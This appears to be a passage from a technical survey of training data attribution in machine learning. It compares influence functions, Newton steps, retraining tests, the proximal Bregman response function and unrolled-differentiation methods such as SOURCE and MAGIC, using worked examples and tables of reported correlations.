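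Outside least squares, a Newton step has an error of its own because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, bound this error using three conditions on the loss over the remaining examples:

- The Hessian changes so little along the step that the gradient left at the end has a length of at most c.
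- Within a distance r of the end point, the curvature is at least m in every direction.
- The ratio c/m is smaller than r.

A minimum then lies within c/m of the estimate, because at any point further away within that region, the loss would still slope down towards the estimate. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model. For a neural network, it is only a local minimum, and retraining might reach a different one.

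Earlier proofs required a positive minimum curvature over a much larger region, often for all possible parameters. Logistic regression has no such minimum, because its curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. Penalizing large weights creates one, but the resulting error bound grows with the inverse cube of the penalty's strength. The penalties used in practice are so weak that the bound is almost uninformative.

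Rubinstein and Hopkins also calculate how the errors grow for a random group of k examples in logistic regression with normally distributed features, when k and d are both far smaller than √N. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the error of a Newton step is about kd/N², and the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is about √(kd) · (k + d)/N².

The true change in the parameters is about √(kd)/N. Dividing the errors by this gives a relative error of roughly √(kd)/N for a Newton step and (k + d)/N for an influence function. The influence function's error combines the two problems from the simple examples, since d/N is the average leverage and k/N is the share of the data removed. With a million examples and 100 parameters, removing one example gives a relative error on the order of 0.001% for the Newton step and 0.01% for the influence function.

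Both errors are necessarily tiny when k and d are far below √N. The proof explains why Newton steps are more accurate, but for random groups it therefore covers only cases where influence functions already work well. Larger gains in accuracy appear in experiments outside this range. In one, Rubinstein and Hopkins used 65,536 artificial examples with 512 features, which is twice √N. Newton steps and doubly rescaled estimates were substantially more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large groups, and the same was true for real film reviews.

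### The 2017 tests

In their original tests, Koh and Liang removed one training example at a time and compared the estimated change in loss on a misclassified test image with the actual change after retraining. They used small models trained on handwritten digits, and two of these models broke the derivation's assumptions.

| Model | Examples removed in turn | Broken assumption | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
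| Logistic regression, 7,840 parameters | 500 | None | Close match |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | The loss has a kink | Pearson correlation of 0.95 after smoothing |
| Convolutional network, 2,616 parameters | 100 | Non-convex and not converged | Pearson correlation of 0.86 |

The support vector machine's loss is zero for examples it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. As with a ReLU, the second derivative doesn't capture the kink where the two parts meet, so the Hessian includes only the penalty on large weights and not how the other examples' losses would limit a change in the parameters. This made the influence estimates much too large. Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a narrow curve when calculating the estimates, without retraining the model, and the estimates then closely matched the changes in the original loss. With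 a curve 100 times wider, the correlation was still 0.91.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" added damping of 0.01 because the network's Hessian had directions of negative curvature after 500,000 training steps. The correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss is impressive under these conditions, but the test was fairly easy in two ways. It covered only the examples with the largest estimates, so it could not reveal an important example with an estimate near zero. Retraining also started from the existing parameters and ran for only 30,000 steps, so the network could stay close to where it was. Estimates for deep networks often fail to match the results of retraining from scratch.

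## Testing influence functions against retraining in deep networks

Influence functions work well for many convex models, but deep networks usually break the assumptions behind them. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum. Influence estimates for deep networks often disagree with retraining, and researchers have argued about whether this makes the estimates wrong.

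### What a nonconvex loss does to the derivation

The derivation doesn't require a convex loss. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that it works at any strict local minimum, a point where every small move raises the loss. The formula estimates how that minimum shifts when an example's weight is reduced. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for any point with a zero gradient and an invertible Hessian. But a nonconvex loss can have many minima, and retraining may not reach the one the formula describes.

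Even a convex loss has many minima if it is flat in some direction. Suppose a model has two weights and two training examples. It predicts w₁ on example A and w₂ on example B, both targets are 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Training starts with both weights at 0 and ends with both at 1. If we remove B, the loss no longer depends on w₂:

- Training from the original starting weights leaves w₂ at 0, so the prediction on B falls from 1 to 0.
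- Training from the finished weights leaves w₂ at 1, so the prediction doesn't change.
- The influence estimate is also zero, because the model fits B perfectly and the loss on B has no gradient.

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so they can have many flat directions like this one.

Negative curvature causes a different problem. In a direction with curvature −5, the formula divides by −5, so the estimated change points opposite to the way gradient descent would move the weights. Schioppa and colleagues found curvature of about −5 in an image classifier whose regularization was only about 0.0001. Making every curvature positive would require damping of more than 5, which would almost erase the estimated change in flatter directions.

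Bae and colleagues avoid negative curvature by using the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian. This matrix treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, its curvature is never negative, but it can be zero in some directions, so the matrix still needs damping.

Damping adds λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, where θ̂ is the vector of trained weights. The influence estimate then approximates retraining with a penalty for moving away from θ̂, which ordinary retraining doesn't have.

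### Tests on networks of increasing size

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. It had one hidden layer of five ReLUs and classified the flowers in Iris, a dataset of 150 examples. They trained it for 60,000 steps, removed one example, and continued training from the same weights for another 7,500 steps. They compared the estimated and actual changes in loss for the 16.6% of training examples with the most influence, measuring loss on the test flower where it was highest.

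When Basu and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. They used the exact Hessian, so an approximate solver can't explain the drop. They attribute the drop to linearization error, because the estimated weight changes also differed much more in length from the real ones than they did with weight decay. But they retrained without a damping penalty, so part of the difference could come from comparing two different interventions.

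Influence estimates agreed less with retraining in larger networks trained on Iris. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 neurons to 50, and it was considerably lower in an eight-layer network than in shallow ones. The highest curvature of the loss rose with depth. In a deeper network, raising weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

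Basu and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one Koh and Liang ran on a small convolutional network. The estimates again agreed well with retraining for the 100 training images with the most influence, although the Spearman correlation varied from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images. The agreement was much worse for 100 training images at the 30th percentile of influence.

They then tested larger networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, they picked the test images with the highest and the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

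| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Digits, highest loss, no weight decay | Photos, highest loss | Photos, median loss | Photos, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
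| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network clearly did best, but the rest of the table is harder to interpret. Weight decay helped every network on digits, while three of the five networks tested on photographs did better without it. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 removed images. With only 40 removals, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.56, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

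The last test used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters, trained on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet. For each of two test photographs, Basu and colleagues removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for two passes through the data. All the correlations between the estimated and measured influences were below 0.15.

This result is weak evidence for or against influence functions, because the measurements from retraining were unreliable. Training for two more epochs on all the images lowered the loss on one test photograph by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. A change shared by all the retrained models wouldn't affect a correlation, but Basu and colleagues also found that their measurements varied widely. Removing one image in 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect than this variation, and Basu and colleagues suggest removing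 groups of images instead.

### Repeating the Iris experiment 50 times

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they think the earlier trend appeared because Basu and colleagues did no statistical tests. The highest curvature still increased with width and depth, so they doubt that curvature explains poor estimates.

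Their version of the experiment was easier, however, because they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its weights. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a logistic regression on the features those layers produce, so its loss is convex no matter how deep the network is. This may be why depth made so little difference.

On digits and photographs, Epifano and colleagues found the same pattern as the earlier study. The correlation between estimated and real effects was significant only for a small fully connected network on digits, and it fell sharply in larger networks. They suspect that the problem lies in the retraining tests rather than the estimates. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on digits, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum. They also show two sets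 of estimates that each have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the real effects, although only one set is close to those effects after rescaling.

Linear estimates get more accurate as the step gets shorter. Removing an example changes its weight in the average loss by only 1/N, which is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for the full set of digits. Epifano and colleagues also suggest that a first-order estimate may be too coarse for such a small change and recommend higher-order terms, but this reasoning seems backwards. The effect of a smaller change is harder to measure by retraining, because ordinary variation in training can hide it.

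### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement to its sources by replacing retraining with the influence estimate one assumption at a time. They trained a network, picked a training example at random, and calculated six versions of the model without it:

1. Train from the original starting weights for 1.5 times the original number of epochs, keeping the original batch order for as long as it lasts.
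2. Train from the finished weights for half the original number of epochs. The difference this makes is the warm-start gap.
3. Add the penalty that corresponds to damping, which gives the proximity gap.
4. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the trained model's predictions. This gives the non-convergence gap, because the original loss would keep improving an unfinished model even if no example were missing.
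5. Replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation, and the loss with a quadratic one. This gives the linearization error.
6. Calculate the influence estimate with an approximate solver, which gives the solver error.

They did this for 20 examples per network and measured how far each replacement moved the model's outputs on the training data. The table shows some of the average distances. The rows aren't comparable because the models have different kinds of output.

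| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, photographs | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
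| Small transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In these neural networks, the linearization and solver errors were much smaller than the three gaps. The transformer had the largest errors, and its largest gap was the non-convergence gap. Bae and colleagues had trained it for only ten epochs because it began to overfit after a few.

The distances make the two errors look slightly less serious than they are. The penalties in steps 3 and 4 keep the model close to its trained state, so removing one example may barely change it, and an estimate of no change could also have a very small error. Correlations are a better test because they show whether the estimates distinguish one example from another. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) adds that solver error has received too little study.

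### The proximal Bregman response function

The model from step 4 is the proximal Bregman response function. If θₛ is the trained model, it is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/N) L_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the last penalizes large changes to the weights. In the first term, Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence. If y is the model's output on example i and yₛ was its output after training, then

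Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ)

Dᵢ is the loss minus its tangent line at the trained output. Subtracting it removes the slope there, so Dᵢ is lowest when the output hasn't changed, even if training stopped early. For squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared change in the output. For classifiers, using Dᵢ is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

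Suppose training stops early, at θ = 4, in the earlier example of removing 15 from ten numbers with a mean of 5.

| Method, without damping | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Continue training without the 15 | −0.11 |
| Continue with and without the 15, and subtract | −1.11 |
| Influence function | −1.10 |
| Proximal Bregman response function | −1.22 |

The extra training hides most of the 15's effect. Continuing with all ten values would have taken θ up to 5, but continuing without the 15 takes it to 3.89, which makes the 15 look almost irrelevant. The influence estimate excludes the extra training and is within 10% of the proximal Bregman response.

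Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The small network mentioned earlier was a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network. Its influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.032 with retraining and 0.974 with the new target. The next table gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlations for networks trained on a tenth of the digits.

| Network | Proximal Bregman response | Retraining from the finished weights | Retraining from the starting weights |
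|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With only 20 removed examples, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily arise by chance, so most of the retraining results are consistent with no relationship. The influence estimates agree much better with the new target, though not always in how they rank the examples. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 probably depends on a few large effects, since its Spearman correlation is 0.52.

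They also continued training with and without a training example and subtracted the results, as in the ten-number example. In four small networks, this raised the Pearson correlation from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. The correlation for the proximal Bregman response was 0.85–0.98. Much of the apparent failure in these networks therefore came from the extra training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a similar comparison as the standard test when only the finished model is available.

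### Where the studies conflict

Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates agreed less well with retraining in wider networks, while Bae and colleagues found that linearization error falls with width. Both findings can be true because, as a network gets wider, its outputs become closer to linear in its weights, but the training data may also leave more of those weights undetermined.

*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) studied influence functions in two-layer ReLU networks trained with a penalty on the distance from their starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, such a network is equivalent to a regression on fixed features, so the effect of removing a training example can be calculated exactly. As the width grew from 10,000 to 80,000 neurons, the Pearson correlation between these calculated effects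 and those measured by retraining rose from 0.977 to 0.996 on digits and from 0.968 to 0.996 on photographs.

The standard influence estimate can still fail in the same networks. Apart from a term that is usually small, Zhang and Zhang prove that its relative error is at least

λ_min / (λ_min + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how similar the training examples are. If λ is a quarter of λ_min, the error is at least 80%.

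This is the leverage problem from linear regression. With a weak penalty, a wide network fits every example almost perfectly, so the residuals and the influence estimates are close to zero. A network trained without one of those examples could still get it badly wrong. The two-weight model is the extreme case, with no penalty. In the breakdown used by Bae and colleagues, its whole disagreement with retraining would come from the warm-start gap and none from linearization.

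The evidence that depth is harmful is weaker. Bae and colleagues varied the depth of a fully connected network from 1 to 15 layers and found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five sources. Basu and colleagues compared LeNet, VGG and ResNet, but these networks differ in size and design as well as depth. Their Iris experiment isolates depth, but it is a small test on one dataset.

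The correlations also depend on which examples are removed. Basu and colleagues mostly removed influential examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones. This is probably one reason the first study found some high correlations with retraining and the second found almost none.

Studies disagree most sharply about whether it matters where retraining starts. Basu and colleagues report that retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished weights gave similar parameters and similar correlations with influence estimates, which they take as support for the shortcut of starting from the finished weights. Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two starting points, the warm-start gap, was one of the largest sources of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining from scratch. They note that earlier tests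 used strong weight decay or trained networks to convergence, both of which reduce such gaps. The shortcut may work well under those conditions, but developers often train networks differently.

### Predictions that fade with further training

Schioppa and colleagues found that influence estimates also depend on how long retraining lasts. Changing one example's weight alters the first update slightly, so every later update starts from slightly different parameters. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between the original and reweighted runs by 1.05 in a direction with curvature −5. The difference is 131 times as large after 100 steps and about 17,000 times as large after 200.

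They prove that, if the example's weight changes by ε, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, C limits how much the change affects the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. The bound is proportional to ε, but it also grows exponentially as training continues. A first-order estimate in ε may therefore need a smaller and smaller ε to stay accurate.

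A bound like this can be far too pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance directly. They gave 16 training examples extra weight while training BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and a ResNet to classify photographs. The distance grew exponentially in both, quickly at first and then more slowly.

To see what this does to influence estimates, they reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. They kept the batch order and other random choices the same, so random differences between runs can't explain the results. For BERT, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

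This is consistent with the small linearization errors in the previous study because the targets are different. The proximal Bregman response function penalizes movement away from the trained model, which keeps the linear estimate accurate, while ordinary training has no such penalty. The experiment tested only scores computed from the model at the start of the test, which ignored the later updates. A linear estimate that followed those updates might stay accurate for longer.

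Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions are suited to predicting the effects of brief fine-tuning. To correct a mistaken prediction, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the answer they wanted, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. This worked much better than relabelling random examples of the same class with BERT, but with the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

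### Whether people need the retraining answer

Finding mislabelled examples is one use of influence functions that doesn't require the exact result of retraining. Bae and colleagues tested it by giving random labels to 10% of a set of digits and ranking each example by its estimated influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% found roughly 80% of the wrong labels, whether the ranking used influence functions or the proximal Bregman response function.

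The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* objects that people usually present influence functions as estimates of how a model would differ if it had been trained without a given example. It finds little evidence that the estimates can predict the effects of changing a dataset, and recommends using them to form hypotheses to test by retraining. A commenter adds that learning an example and then unlearning it is different from never having seen it.

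The objection is stronger for some gaps than for others. The non-convergence gap mostly reflects the effect of extra training, which is unrelated to the removed example, so leaving out that effect makes the estimate more useful. The proximity gap is harder to defend, because the penalty exists to make the calculation possible and few users would have asked for it. Part of the mismatch may also be random variation between training runs, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue.

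The warm-start gap is the most serious for anyone who wants to know how a model would behave if it had never been trained on some of its data. In the two-weight model, the influence estimate and the proximal Bregman response are both zero for example B, although the model's prediction on B depends entirely on B being in the training data. Someone deciding which data to leave out of the next training run could wrongly conclude that B makes no difference.

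## Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation treats training as one long computation, with each training example's weight in the loss as an input, and differentiates the final output with respect to those weights. Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can't account for how training produced it. Unrolled differentiation can, and it needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training has converged or that the loss has a single minimum.

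### Two steps of gradient descent

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two training examples, A with a target of 4 and B with a target of 2. The loss on each is half the squared error, and A's loss has weight w. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.25, so each step subtracts

0.25 × [w(θ − 4) + (θ − 2)]

from θ. With w = 1, the first step takes θ to 1.5 and the second takes it to 2.25. The derivative of θ with respect to w builds up along the way:

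1. After the first step, it is −0.25 × (0 − 4) = 1.
2. The second step halves this, because a higher θ has less distance left to cover. It also adds a new contribution from A, −0.25 × (1.5 − 4) = 0.625. The total is 1.125.

The linear estimate of the effect of removing A is therefore −1.125. Training without A ends at 0.875, so the true change is −1.375. An influence function calculated at θ = 2.25 gives −0.875, because it treats the half-trained model as if it had reached a minimum. The gradient of 1.125 is exact, so the linear estimate's error of 0.25 comes entirely from linearization. A's weight acts in both steps, which makes the final θ depend on w².

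With many parameters, let r be the rate at which they change with the weight of example z. Each training step updates it by the same rule:

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ − η∇L_z(θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only when the batch contains z (divided by the batch size if the loss is an average). Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a program can update r during training without storing earlier steps, but this covers only one training example at a time. Working backwards from a test loss, as in ordinary backpropagation, covers every training example at once but requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order.

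### SOURCE and the meaning of damping

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid storing every state by dividing the run into a few segments. Their method, SOURCE, treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each segment. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the example's average gradient by

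(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own e^(−ηKσ), so later training erases an example's effect in steep directions and preserves it in flat ones.

With 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives 1.00 for a curvature of 1, the same as the 1/σ in an influence function. For a curvature of 0.001, it gives 9.95, while 1/σ is 1,000. The smaller number is more realistic, since 100 short steps can't move the parameters far in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

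A damped influence function uses 1/(σ + λ) instead. With λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 here, this gives 0.91 and 9.90, close to the SOURCE values. So an influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and the damping represents the limited length of training. This is a better reason for damping than making the Hessian invertible, but only if the damping matches the actual amount of training.

Bae and colleagues used three segments and six saved checkpoints in their experiments. This took six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation to the Hessian.

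### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example usually changes a model too little to measure reliably, so recent tests remove many at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). For one test example, researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the test example.
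3. Predict each output by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

They then average the correlations over many test examples.

Like any rank correlation, the LDS is unaffected by errors of scale. It is also unaffected by any error that all the subsets share, such as underestimating how much the loss rises when the dataset shrinks. People often want to know what would happen if they removed a group of similar examples, and random subsets are a fairly easy test by comparison.

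Bae and colleagues retrained on each of 100 subsets between 5 and 100 times, with different random choices, and averaged the outputs. SOURCE used checkpoints from a single run and scored higher than influence functions and TRAK on regression, image and text tasks. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, approximates the model as linear around its final parameters and uses random projections to reduce the dimension of the gradients.

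They also tested two situations that influence functions handle badly: stopping after three passes through the data, and training on one dataset and then another. An influence function cannot represent when the model saw an example. SOURCE did best in both. But when they removed only one example, every method's score dropped sharply.

### The exact gradient of one run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and computes the gradient without these approximations. The main obstacle is memory. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), applying automatic differentiation directly would require terabytes of storage even for a small digit classifier.

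Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the training state at only a few points. When the backward pass needs a missing state, REPLAY reruns training from the nearest earlier saved state, which works because the run is deterministic. It divides the run into k segments, then divides each segment again when the backward pass reaches it. For 1,024 steps and k = 2, it keeps about 20 states instead of 1,024, but repeats about ten runs' worth of training steps. A larger k reduces the repetition but uses more memory. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom report that one gradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

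Each backward pass covers all the training examples but only one test output, so the compute required grows with the number of test examples. TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate Hessian) are much slower for a single test example, but each additional one requires little extra compute.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to use fewer backward passes by attributing weighted combinations of test losses and then estimating the individual results. With 50 backward passes for 500 test images, their best method had an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per image. It beat the other shortcuts they tried but lost much of MAGIC's accuracy.

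### Why training has to be smooth

An exact gradient can still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through standard training often gives infinite values, partly because the final model can respond erratically to small changes in the training setup.

The square root in the Adam optimizer can make derivatives through the training run very large. Adam divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 when v is 10⁻¹². When Ilyas and Engstrom trained the language model Gemma-2B, they added 10⁻⁶ under the square root, which reduces the slope at the same v to about 500.

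One can check smoothness without computing any gradient by changing the example weights by a small amount, adding the same change again, and comparing the effects of the two steps on the final output. This takes three training runs. If the effects are very different, no straight line can predict the output well.

Engstrom and colleagues made several training recipes smooth by modifying them. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler fix. They train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The gradient then leaves out the effect of data the model saw during those steps. So MAGIC's gradients are exact, but sometimes for a recipe altered to make it easier to differentiate.

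### How close to linear the results are

The table shows LDS results for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for two fine-tuned language models. The last column gives the results for TRAK and EK-FAC.

| Model and study | Share of data removed | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 | No better than chance |
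| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.909 | not tested |
| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.778 | not tested |
| GPT-2-style model, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 | not tested |
| GPT-2-style model, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.996 | not tested |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which were designed to predict the average over many training runs, because the test scores them on the outcome of one particular run. Even a perfect prediction of the average could score badly if an example's effect varies a lot between runs.

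MAGIC's own scores are still striking, and its predictions didn't need the rescaling that earlier methods did. For a random 1% of the data, the final loss in these settings is close to linear in the example weights. Much of the trouble with influence functions in deep networks must therefore come from estimating the wrong gradient rather than from the linear approximation. This fits the breakdown in the previous section, where linearization was one of the smaller of the five sources of disagreement.

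The linear estimate becomes less accurate as the change to the training data grows. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data, the scores fell, which they attribute to curvature. The image classifier's score in the table falls from 0.909 to 0.778, while the GPT-2-style model's doesn't fall. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier from scratch but only fine-tuned the language model, on 2,048 examples. Curvature probably matters less in a short run from a good starting point, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

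### Long runs and high learning rates

The effect of a small change can grow over a long training run. Lee and colleagues found that the gradient in their 86-million-parameter model grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as it passed backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³, but the usual 32-bit formats can only hold values up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

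The scores of 0.17–0.22 after clipping are limited evidence against linearity, because a clipped gradient is no longer exact and each score came from only 12 retrained subsets. The tests on shorter stretches of training are more informative. In a model with 152 million parameters, MAGIC scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on four stretches of 100 steps. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the longer stretch also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

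Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left an example out of a single update, continued the rest of the run as before, and compared the resulting change in loss with a first-order estimate. The estimate was more accurate at lower learning rates. For a small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual changes was 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.28 to 0.67 as they cut the learning rate by a factor of 12. The estimate was also more accurate for updates near the end of training, which have fewer steps after them.

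They attribute most of the remaining error to linearization. But their method builds on a formula that approximates the Hessian at each step, and that approximation may cause part of the error.

Earlier formulas introduced a more avoidable error by assuming plain gradient descent, when developers usually train with AdamW. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73.

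### An exact gradient can still be saturated

In the two-weight model from the previous section, the weight w₂ depends only on example B. Training moves w₂ from 0 to its target of 1, but the influence estimate for B is zero. Suppose each step moves w₂ a tenth of the way to the target. The table compares the exact gradient with the real effect of removing B.

| Training steps | Final w₂ | Real fall when B is removed | Estimate from the exact gradient |
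|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

After 100 steps, giving B half as much weight would still take w₂ to 0.994. The output is almost flat when B's weight is near 1 and falls steeply only as it approaches 0. This is the same saturation that makes gradient times input fail, and differentiating through training doesn't fix it.

A high LDS doesn't rule this out. If researchers remove a random 1% of the data, only about one subset in a hundred leaves out any particular example. An error in the estimated effect of one irreplaceable example therefore barely changes the score. Someone who wants to know whether a model memorized a particular document should still retrain without it.

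### Why the random seed matters

The random seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. Different seeds can lead training to different minima, where the same example may have different effects. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The scores predicted the results of retraining well within a single run, but the rank correlations between runs were at most 0.09.

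Broader patterns were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. People planning to train a new model may therefore learn more from scores for types of data than for individual blocks.

For a new run with an unknown seed, the expected squared error of any prediction is the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome over seeds, plus the variance of the outcomes. A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. MAGIC removes the variance by fixing the seed, but its predictions then apply only to that run. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds to estimate the average effect.

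Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead propose distributional training data attribution, which predicts the whole distribution of trained models. The mean can hide important changes. If a model always outputs 0 when trained with an example, but outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability without it, removing the example doesn't change the mean. In one of their regression tasks, removing a certain training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

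This view also explains some of the poor results for leave-one-out retraining. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it. A low correlation based on a few runs is therefore weak evidence about whether the estimate is right on average. Using the same seeds for both sets of runs can reduce the noise, but only if the paired runs stay similar.

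### What influence functions estimate across runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the gradient from unrolled differentiation eventually approaches the influence function at the minimum where training settles, plus a component along the flat directions there that depends on the history of the run. This holds even when the loss has many minima. They assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, that training settles at a local minimum, and that the example's loss has no slope along the flat directions at that minimum.

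On this interpretation, an influence function turns a model trained on all the data into an approximate sample from the distribution of models that training without the example could produce. Repeating this for many seeds estimates that distribution, but doesn't predict which model a particular retraining run will reach.

In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat component had almost no effect on the outputs. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for large networks, which have many more flat directions and whose training often stops early.

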